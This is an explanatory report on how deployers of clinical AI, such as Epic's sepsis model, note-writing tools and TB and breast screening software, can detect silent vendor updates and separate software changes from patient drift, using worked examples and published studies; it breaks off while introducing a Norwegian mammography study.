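# Detecting silent performance changes in clinical AI after vendor updates

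## How a clinical AI product changes after a hospital installs it

Clinical AI is software that applies machine learning to patient care. Some products estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and others mark suspicious areas on X-rays or draft visit notes. The vendor sells the product, and the deployer is the hospital, clinic or screening program that uses it on patients. A deployer can test a product before relying on it, but the results apply only to the version tested. A silent update is a later change to the software, made by the vendor or one of its suppliers, that nobody tells the deployer about.

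Showing that a product changed is fairly easy. It takes more evidence to show that the product now gives wrong results for some patients it used to get right, and still more to show that it got worse overall.

### The layers of one product

Hyperscribe, a note-writing tool from Canvas Medical, turns the recorded conversation of a visit into entries in the patient's electronic record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Canvas, describe the tool's five stages in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Speech recognition produces a transcript with the speakers labeled. The software then splits the transcript into separate instructions, fills in the details of each, converts them into structured entries such as a diagnosis or a laboratory order, and logs every step.

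Canvas tested Hyperscribe with language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are foundation models, large general-purpose models that many companies build products on. A vendor typically rents a model that runs on another company's computers. The vendor's product sends each request to an API endpoint (a network address), and the model returns the text.

Any part of this chain can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from changes to the system around it, such as prompts, filters, retrieval and request routing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) adds changes to the record templates that a note-writing tool reads, which are on the hospital's side. The table adds changes to products that score patients or read scans.

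| Layer | Example of a change | Who controls it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | More training, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money | The foundation model's maker, or the vendor if it owns the model | The maker; the vendor if the maker announces it |
| Prompt and filters | New standing instructions sent with every transcript | The vendor | The vendor |
| Threshold | A higher score needed before the software raises an alert | The vendor, or the deployer where the product allows it | Whoever changed it; staff may notice more or fewer alerts |
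| Retrieval data | Different documents or patient history added to each request | The vendor for shared material, the deployer for its own records | Whoever maintains the data |
| Serving software | Requests routed to another model, or less computing time for each | The model's maker, a cloud host or the vendor | The company that runs the servers |
| Source of the inputs | A scanner upgrade, a new laboratory kit, a new record template | The deployer and the equipment's maker | The department concerned, though perhaps not the people who oversee the AI |

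Some information about a change is lost before it reaches the hospital. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave them dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the company's safety documents. A vendor that pays for access to one of these models has the same difficulty, unless its contract gives it more information than the public gets.

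Hospitals may not even get a version number. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial note-writing products and could not get a version identifier for any of them. They made some of the notes in June 2026 and most in August, and could label each batch only by date, so they had no way to look up whether a vendor had changed its model in July.

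Some vendors announce changes. Microsoft, which sells the note-writing product Dragon Copilot, tests a new model against the existing one before putting it into use, according to its *Transparency whitepaper*. In the release notes for version 3.4.3, Microsoft lists some changes under "no action required", which reach users automatically. For example, when a nurse says "Foley", the software now records an indwelling urethral catheter. Microsoft published this update, so it was not silent, but the hospital did not choose it or its date.

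A hospital that builds its own tool no longer depends on a product vendor, but it still depends on the company that makes the model. Singapore General Hospital built its note-writing tool, Note Buddy, in-house, and *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The telehealth company Included Health also built its own tool. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) explains that the tool's requests pass through an internal layer that routes them to outside transcription and language-model companies. Included Health controls that routing but can't control how those companies change their models.

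Regulators do not require surveillance of most note-writing tools. Under the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool that only transcribes or summarizes a visit for a clinician to review is not a medical device, so the surveillance duties of device makers do not apply. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England asks hospitals to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

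### Updates and drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy, whatever the cause. Much of it comes from patients and medical practice while the software stays exactly as it was. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group that the MHRA hosted, and they sort drift by which probability moves:

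- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. A clinic that begins to see younger patients produces it.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), how common the outcome is. COVID-19 did this to pneumonia.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. If a guideline revises the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, the same test result gets a different label.

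The group also classifies a changed threshold as concept drift and a scanner's software update as covariate drift. These categories describe what changed in the data, so a deployer still has to find out who made the change to know whom to contact.

The timing of a performance change helps identify its cause. Patients and habits mostly change slowly, so the drift they cause tends to be gradual. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four models that predicted death in hospital from Maryland discharge records. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, and then their performance declined gradually.

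An update tends to change performance abruptly, on a single date. Canvas scored seven successive versions of its Hyperscribe product on the same 823 cases, using a language model to grade each note against criteria written by clinicians. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% through the first four versions, as the company changed prompts, guardrails and data formats. It rose to 94.7% with the fifth version, which introduced newer foundation models. These were the vendor's own development tests, and the change was an improvement, but the results show how much a third-party foundation model can affect performance compared with the parts a vendor writes itself.

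This rule has exceptions. A new clinical guideline can change practice within weeks, and a vendor's update can have a gradual effect if the vendor moves customers over in stages. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a sudden change that had a gradual effect at the health provider Clalit. Clalit used a model to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care, and one input was each patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. The distribution of this input had been stable since January 2018, but after Clalit's laboratories adopted a new test kit in March 2023, it shifted gradually over 18 months. The shift was probably gradual because a patient's stored result changes only when the patient is tested again. Clalit's input monitoring detected the shift in mid-2023. The enzyme had little weight in the model, and the paper reports no harm to the model's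 predictions.

Causes can also coincide. If a vendor updates a pneumonia model in the week that influenza arrives, staff cannot separate the two effects using a graph of alerts. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine how much of a decline each cause explains.

A deployer can help separate software changes from changes in patients by testing each version on a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. Because the cases stay the same, a different score points to the software, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. The grading must also stay fixed. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction they gave to the AI models checking for errors, the share of suspected errors that those models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A reference set of stored scans cannot show the effect of a scanner upgrade because the old scanner produced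 those scans.

In shadow running, the deployer or vendor instead runs a second version on current patients' cases, without showing its output to clinicians, and compares that output with the output of the version in use. Both versions then process cases from the same patients, scanner and influenza season. This requires access to both versions at once, which a deployer may not have if the vendor has already switched off the old one.

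### Two versions, 1,000 patients

In an invented example, two versions of a program assess the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Each version scores each patient from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold of 0.5. A version is right when it flags a diseased patient or does not flag a healthy one.

| Patients | Both versions right | Only the old version right | Only the new version right | Both versions wrong |
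|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the disease | 73 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 900 without it | 800 | 10 | 28 | 62 |
| All 1,000 | 873 | 17 | 40 | 70 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a version flags. It rises from 80% in the old version (73 + 7 = 80 of the 100 diseased patients) to 85% in the new one. Specificity, the share of healthy patients left unflagged, rises from 90% to 92%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, rises from 47% (80 of 170) to 54% (85 of 157).

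The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calculating it requires the patients' scores, which the table omits, so we will assume it rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

The new version is better on all of these measures, but it gets 17 patients wrong whom the old version got right. Each of these errors is called a negative flip, and in seven of them a sick patient no longer triggers an alert. The averages hide these errors because the new version also gets 40 patients right whom the old version got wrong. The seven missed alerts could matter more if they are concentrated in one group of patients. Guan and colleagues describe a way this could happen, called catastrophic forgetting,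 in which a model trained on new data can become less accurate for a rare condition or a small group of patients.

Hyperscribe's published summary scores also do not show how many individual cases got worse. The median rose by 11 points, but a quarter of the fifth version's scores were still 81% or below.

An update can also change the number and accuracy of a hospital's alerts without changing AUROC. Suppose another version ranks all 1,000 patients exactly as the old one did but gives everyone a somewhat higher score. With the threshold still at 0.5, it might flag 90 of the diseased patients and 180 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity rises to 90%, alerts increase from 170 to 270, and PPV drops to 33%. AUROC stays at 0.90 because the order of the patients is the same. Something similar happens without any update. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney-injury models that kept ranking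 patients well while their predicted risks moved away from the true rates.

PPV can fall even when the program hasn't changed. If only 50 of the next 1,000 patients have the disease, the old version flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but its PPV falls from 47% to 30%. A deployer that tracks only PPV could blame the vendor for a drop caused by a seasonal decline in cases.

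### Why a decline can go unseen

All of these measures need the true diagnosis, which often arrives late. A cancer that the software misses on a screening image may not be found until the next screening, or until the woman has symptoms. Treatment can also confuse the record if an alert leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted. Guan and colleagues set out the standard alarm, which goes off when accuracy in a recent period falls more than a set margin below its original value, so it has to wait for the true diagnoses.

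In the meantime, a deployer can watch the outputs, such as the share of patients flagged each week. This can reveal a change quickly, but it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse. For this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* for separate statistical tests to detect a shift in the data and a loss of accuracy. They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

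Serious cases are rare, so results are hard to interpret even when they arrive promptly. If a hospital has ten true cases a month and a program's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the expected number of misses rises from two to three. But at 80% sensitivity, the program would miss three or more cases in about one month out of three by chance, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Measuring overall agreement with clinicians does not solve this problem. In an example constructed by Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI checker reviews 100 notes, five of them unsafe. It passes all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, yet agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes.

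Clinicians see one output at a time. A doctor who treats 20 of the 1,000 hypothetical patients has about a one-in-seven chance of seeing any of the seven sick people the new version no longer flags, and would not know that the old version had flagged that person. Doctors notice changes in a note's style more easily than a missing sentence. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians remarked after an upgrade that the notes had become more formal and repeated diagnoses less often.

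*Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before seeing the AI's draft, to catch omissions that routine review misses. This would work well for a common fault, but if an update made the software drop an important fact from one note in 100, a clinician checking at that rate would encounter the error only about once in 2,000 notes.

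## The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis model that works inside its electronic record system, which many US hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. In 2022, Epic released version 2, which is a different kind of model. Outside researchers have tested both versions, and one study tested them on the same patients.

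### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of version 1 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its PPV was 12%. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert could help most.

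The researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the Epic sepsis model, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but considers its definition, based only on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. Epic (2021) publicized a separate study in which version 1's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes.

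### A rise in alerts without an update

The University of Michigan turned off version 1's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, and other hospitals saw the same increase. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

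Version 1's weights are fixed, so this drift came from a change in the patients rather than an update. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left them with patients who were sicker on average. The cancellations alone can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who scored higher than the hospitals' usual ones.

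It is less clear whether those extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call them spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Rotalinti and colleagues would call that concept drift, and an influx of sicker patients covariate drift. If patients were simply sicker, the alerts may have been as accurate as before and the hospital needed more people to answer them, but if the relationship between fever and sepsis had changed, the alerts were misleading. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right. Karandeep Singh, who led Michigan's clinical AI committee, is an author of both papers.

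The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% over four weeks and then leveled off, without the abrupt jump typical of an update. The pandemic also made the cause easy to guess. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a routine update to the record system can change how it defines a variable the model uses, so in an ordinary month, staff who saw alerts double would also have to consider the record system as a possible cause.

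Some sepsis models reacted differently to the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on past records from two German hospitals, not in live use. They found no surge in alerts and no significant loss of AUROC during the pandemic, but the sepsis models' predicted risks moved away from the actual rates. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, a healthcare software vendor.

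### Both versions on the same patients

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic announced this update, and hospitals could choose whether and when to adopt it. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Some may have stayed for good reasons, such as staff routines built around the old alerts.

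The update improved the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Sepsis developed in 7,401 of them. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | Visits and stays | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that threshold |
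|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same systems, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. It therefore produced 6 to 13 false alarms for each true alarm, compared with 3 to 7 for version 2. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

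The study's method of comparison is useful to any deployer. When all four systems switched their alerts from version 1 to version 2, they kept version 1 running in shadow, so both versions scored the same patients. A shift in the patients like the one in 2020 would have affected both. Nothing else about the alerts changed at the switch, so staff followed the same routine as before.

The comparison is still biased toward version 2 in one respect, because staff saw only version 2's alerts. The researchers counted patients as septic if they had signs of organ failure and staff had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering both, the patient is more likely to be counted as septic and the alert as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four systems, which suggests this effect was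 small. Running both versions without showing staff the alerts would have avoided it, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The study also leaves out a group of patients for whom version 2 may have been worse than version 1. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much before then. Version 1 has no such restriction. To treat the versions equally, the researchers excluded everyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that switched to version 2 had no reliable score for these patients before their sepsis began, and the study does not show how many of them version 1 would have detected.

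Readers also can't work out the number of negative flips from the published totals. If each version catches 60 of 100 septic patients, they may be the same 60, or the two groups may overlap by as few as 20. With an overlap of 20, version 2 would miss 40 patients whom version 1 caught. The number of negative flips could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40. Each health system has both versions' scores for each patient, so it could count the flips.

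### Thresholds and local tuning

A hospital can't keep its old threshold when it moves to version 2. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for version 1, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Singh described the version 1 score as the percentage chance that a patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. Version 2's score also runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a probability, so a 6 on the new scale means something different.

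In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. A threshold of 9 flagged 21% of them, so a threshold of 6 would have flagged at least as many.

Another hospital's threshold for version 2 is no safer to copy. Epic suggested starting with 25. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of septic patients, so 25 would catch fewer. At Emory, 25 would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the 37 in the table. Even within Mass General Brigham, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. New versions of imaging software can shift thresholds in the same way.

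One reason for the differences is that "version 2" refers to many models. Epic fixes the design and the list of inputs, but a hospital can train the model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits and stays from the first five months of 2023. Each of the four systems in the larger study also tuned version 2 on its own data. A sixth study site, Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, used the general version without local tuning.

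All four systems had tuned version 2 before they switched from version 1, so the study can't separate the benefit of Epic's new design from that of training on local patients. A hospital that adopts version 2 without tuning it might see a smaller improvement. Epic tells its customers to validate and customize the model locally, according to a spokesperson quoted by the health journalist Anuja Vaidya.

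A hospital therefore can't rely on the version number alone to detect changes. If it retrains version 2 on newer patients, the scores can change while the name stays the same. The hospital would also need to log the date of each tuning, the data used and the threshold. Dutta and colleagues kept the version, training settings and calibration constant throughout their study and found no drift in weekly AUROC.

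### How the choice of measurement changes the result

The same model can look excellent or mediocre on the same patients, depending on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues analyzed 31,951 hospital visits and stays at Tufts in two ways, using Epic's suggested threshold of 25 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

The first analysis was at patient level, as is common in medical journals, so each stay got a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

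The second analysis was at the prediction level. Starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then develops sepsis on Friday, a few hours after a fourth alert. The patient-level method counts one success and discards the first three alerts. The prediction-level method counts those three as false, which is closer to the nurses' experience. Short stays also make the patient-level results look better. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm, while half of those with sepsis stayed for almost a week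 or longer.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come just before the sepsis. A hospital could therefore make its alerts less accurate by changing the mute setting, even if the model stayed the same.

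Other studies found a smaller gap between the two methods. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC was 0.89 at patient level and 0.84 at prediction level, with the same eight-hour window. In the four-system study, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 at patient level and 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Tufts used the untuned model and averaged its results hour by hour. It isn't clear how much each contributed to its larger drop.

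A patient-level figure suits a hospital that uses the score once, to put someone on a watch list, and a prediction-level figure is better for judging repeated alerts. The two figures are not comparable, so a hospital that compared a vendor's patient-level AUROC of 0.86 with its own prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 could conclude that an update had made the model worse when nothing had changed.

The definition of sepsis has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three definitions in common use:

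- Sepsis-3, which researchers favor and on which Epic trained version 2, requires suspected infection and organ failure. It identified 5,832 cases, and the AUROC was 0.89.
- SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, looks for signs of inflammation along with organ failure. It identified 2,366 cases, and the AUROC was 0.94.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure. It identified 3,881 cases, and the AUROC was 0.85.

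The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 0.09. An earlier emergency department study, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found that version 2 scored 0.13 higher than version 1 (0.90 versus 0.77). So changing the definition of sepsis can shift the AUROC by more than half as much as replacing the model. Published results for version 1 also vary widely, partly because studies define sepsis differently. It scored 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test and 0.83 in another hospital's study that identified sepsis from billing codes.

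It also matters whether the model warns of sepsis before doctors suspect it. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. In one test, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment were counted. Version 2 did better in the four-system study, where its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when sepsis is suspected). Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss in performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their results include one clear exception, a fall in AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

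### When treatment makes a good model look worse

If a sepsis alert prompts treatment that prevents organ failure, the alert counts as a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would become septic without the model's help. The model flags 240 patients, including 60 of the 100, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its true PPV is 25%. If the alerts prompt treatment that prevents sepsis in 30 of those 60, the records will contain 70 septic patients, of whom the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity will then appear to be 43% and its PPV 12.5%, and more effective treatment would lower both figures further.

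*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this distortion in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and observed PPV by about 65%, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. A hospital could respond by retraining or abandoning a model that was helping its patients.

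Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its accuracy while its use harms patients. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor predicted outlook, more of those people may die, which makes the predictions look right.

When a sepsis alert prompts treatment that prevents organ failure, the model looks worse. The alert also prompts extra cultures and antibiotics, which make the model look better because more patients then fit the definition of sepsis. The studies of version 2 don't measure either effect or establish whether version 2 reduces deaths.

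Ansari and colleagues review several remedies, and each has a cost:

- A hospital can withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group. This gives a sound estimate, but once staff rely on the alerts, the patients without them may be at risk.
- It can track patients' outcomes, such as deaths, in place of the model's accuracy. If outcomes fail to improve, however, the cause may be that clinicians ignore the alerts or that no effective treatment exists. If they do improve, the season or some other change in care may be responsible.
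- It can add treatment to the model as another input. This works only if the model also includes everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, which is rarely true. It can even make the problem worse, because the model may learn that treated patients are at higher risk and raise their scores just as treatment lowers their real risk.

Their own proposal is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back. Let E be the change in the rate of the outcome that the model caused, which is negative if the model prevented cases. The corrected sensitivity is

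1 − (share of all patients who had the outcome without an alert) ÷ (observed outcome rate − E)

Of the 1,000 patients in the example, 70 became septic, 40 of them without an alert. The alerts prevented another 30 cases, so E is −0.03. The formula gives 1 − 0.04 ÷ (0.07 + 0.03), or 60%, which is the true figure.

The hospital can't observe E, so it has to estimate E from the effect of treatment and the share of patients treated before and after it started using the model. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points on average, and the share treated rises from 10% to 20%, then E is −0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or −0.03. In the simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the model's true sensitivity, specificity and PPV.

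The correction requires the hospital to have an accurate estimate of the effect of treatment. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would be misleading, and no test can confirm that the hospital has accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, and it works only for models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient or stay. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the correction does not yet apply to it.

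## New versions of tuberculosis and breast screening software

Screening programs for tuberculosis (TB) use AI to choose who gets a laboratory test. The software scores each person's chest X-ray from 0 to 100. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for Xpert, a molecular test for the TB bacterium. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tests but misses more people with TB.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended this kind of software in March 2021, after reviewing evaluations of three products. By June 2022, two of the three already had newer versions: CAD4TB, from Delft Imaging Systems in the Netherlands, and qXR, from Qure.ai in India. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compares the old and new versions of both on the same 12,890 X-rays. The images came from people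 with symptoms at three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and Xpert had found TB in 4,308 of them. The Stop TB Partnership, an international organization in Geneva, kept the images on its own server, and the vendors never had access to them.

Both updates improved average performance.

| Product and version | AUROC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
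| CAD4TB 6 | 0.823 | 62 | 61% |
| CAD4TB 7 | 0.903 | 50 | 73% |
| qXR 2 | 0.872 | 61 | 67% |
| qXR 3 | 0.906 | 60 | 74% |

The new versions also had a higher AUROC in every subgroup the researchers checked, including older people and people who had previously had TB. Only the new versions met WHO's target of 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity for this kind of test.

### A clinic that keeps its old threshold

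Suppose a program screens 20,000 people, of whom 3,800 have TB, the 19% rate that Qin and colleagues use in their modeling. The program runs CAD4TB version 6 with a threshold of 62, which catches 89.9% of the people with TB. The vendor then installs version 7, and nobody changes the threshold.

The closest published figure for version 7 is a sensitivity of 88.2% at a threshold of 58. Sensitivity can't be higher at 62, so the program loses at least 1.7 percentage points, which means about 65 more missed cases.

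| | Version 6 at 62 | Version 7 at 58 | Version 7 at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with TB missed | 385 | 450 | 385 |
| Xpert tests needed | 9,670 | 7,240 | 7,820 |
| Share of tests that find TB | 35% | 46% | 44% |

The program's records would not show the extra patients missed after the update, because people who score below the threshold don't get tested. The records would show a quarter fewer Xpert tests, with a larger share of them finding TB, so the update would look like a pure improvement. If the program had lowered its threshold to 50, it would have missed no more patients than before and still done about 1,850 fewer tests.

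How much sensitivity a program loses depends on the threshold it keeps. Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that stays at 60, where sensitivity falls from 92% to 88%. A more cautious program, with a lower threshold, would lose more. Version 6 catches nearly everyone with TB at any threshold up to about 48, but version 7 catches only 91.5% at 44. At 69, however, version 6 catches 81% and version 7 catches between 80% and 88%, so a program using that threshold would probably find more patients after the update.

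This happens because version 7 gives more extreme scores. The median score rose from 81 to 97 for people with TB and fell from 53 to 10 for people without it, which is why the AUROC improved so much. But a minority of people with TB now score very low. A tenth of them scored below 61 in version 6, and a tenth scored below 50 in version 7. A threshold of about 60 therefore misses more people with TB in version 7 than it did in version 6.

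A program that kept its threshold for qXR would not have had this problem. At a threshold of 50, the old version catches 93.0% of people with TB and the new one 92.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of people who can skip the Xpert test rises from 51% to 58%. Yet qXR's average score also fell, by 7.7 points, mostly because people without TB scored lower. A program can easily monitor the average score, but it can't tell from a fall in that score whether the software is missing more people with TB.

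These results all come from stored images. Qin and colleagues say that new versions reach users around the world automatically, but they do not describe a real screening program that kept its old threshold after an update and missed patients as a result. Xpert also misses some TB, so a few people in the "healthy" group probably had it.

### Choosing a new threshold

Other researchers have found the same problem with CAD4TB. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, called for caution by users and regulation by authorities because the versions need different thresholds. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* again found that version 7 performed better than version 6 in South Africa and Lesotho. Thresholds differed between versions and between patient groups, and performance varied with the X-ray equipment.

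As with Epic's sepsis model, a threshold that suits one site may not suit another. In Dhaka, version 7 reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in the Tondo district of Manila that used the same version with a threshold of 25 to 32. The project's records showed that radiologists on site had been sending 35% of people for a sputum test, so it started with a threshold of 25, which gave the same share. Two weeks later the share had risen to 37.5%, and staff raised the threshold to 28.

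After eight months they raised the threshold again, to 32. Referrals fell from 32.6% of people screened to less than 25%, and the share of people found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. A change in who came for screening may explain some of the fall in TB detection. Even so, the four-point increase coincided with a drop of about a quarter in referrals, and the gap between CAD4TB's two versions in Dhaka was 12 points.

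Min's method could also help a program during an update, because it needs no new diagnoses. In the example of 20,000 people, version 6 sent 48% of them for an Xpert test. If staff lowered version 7's threshold until it also sent 48%, the threshold would fall below 44, and the software would detect more than 91.5% of people with TB. The program would spend as much on tests as before and find more patients. This works only if the new version ranks patients at least as well as the old one, and someone has to establish that first.

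Independent evidence on new versions tends to arrive late. Qin and colleagues want an evaluation center that tests each new version quickly, as if it were a new product. Three years after their paper, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) noted that nobody had independently compared versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, another product WHO recommends. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a new independent evaluation in 2024. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, a repost of the WHO announcement, adds that all three products from the 2021 review had newer versions by then.

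### Cancers that gained and lost the top score

None of the TB results show how many individual patients flipped. A Norwegian study of breast screening did publish those counts.

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read each examination independently and discuss any that either finds suspicious before deciding whether to call the woman back. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018 through versions 1.7 and 2.1 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. About a tenth of the examinations scored 10 with each version, so a score of 10 meant roughly the same thing in both, which was not true of CAD4TB's scores.

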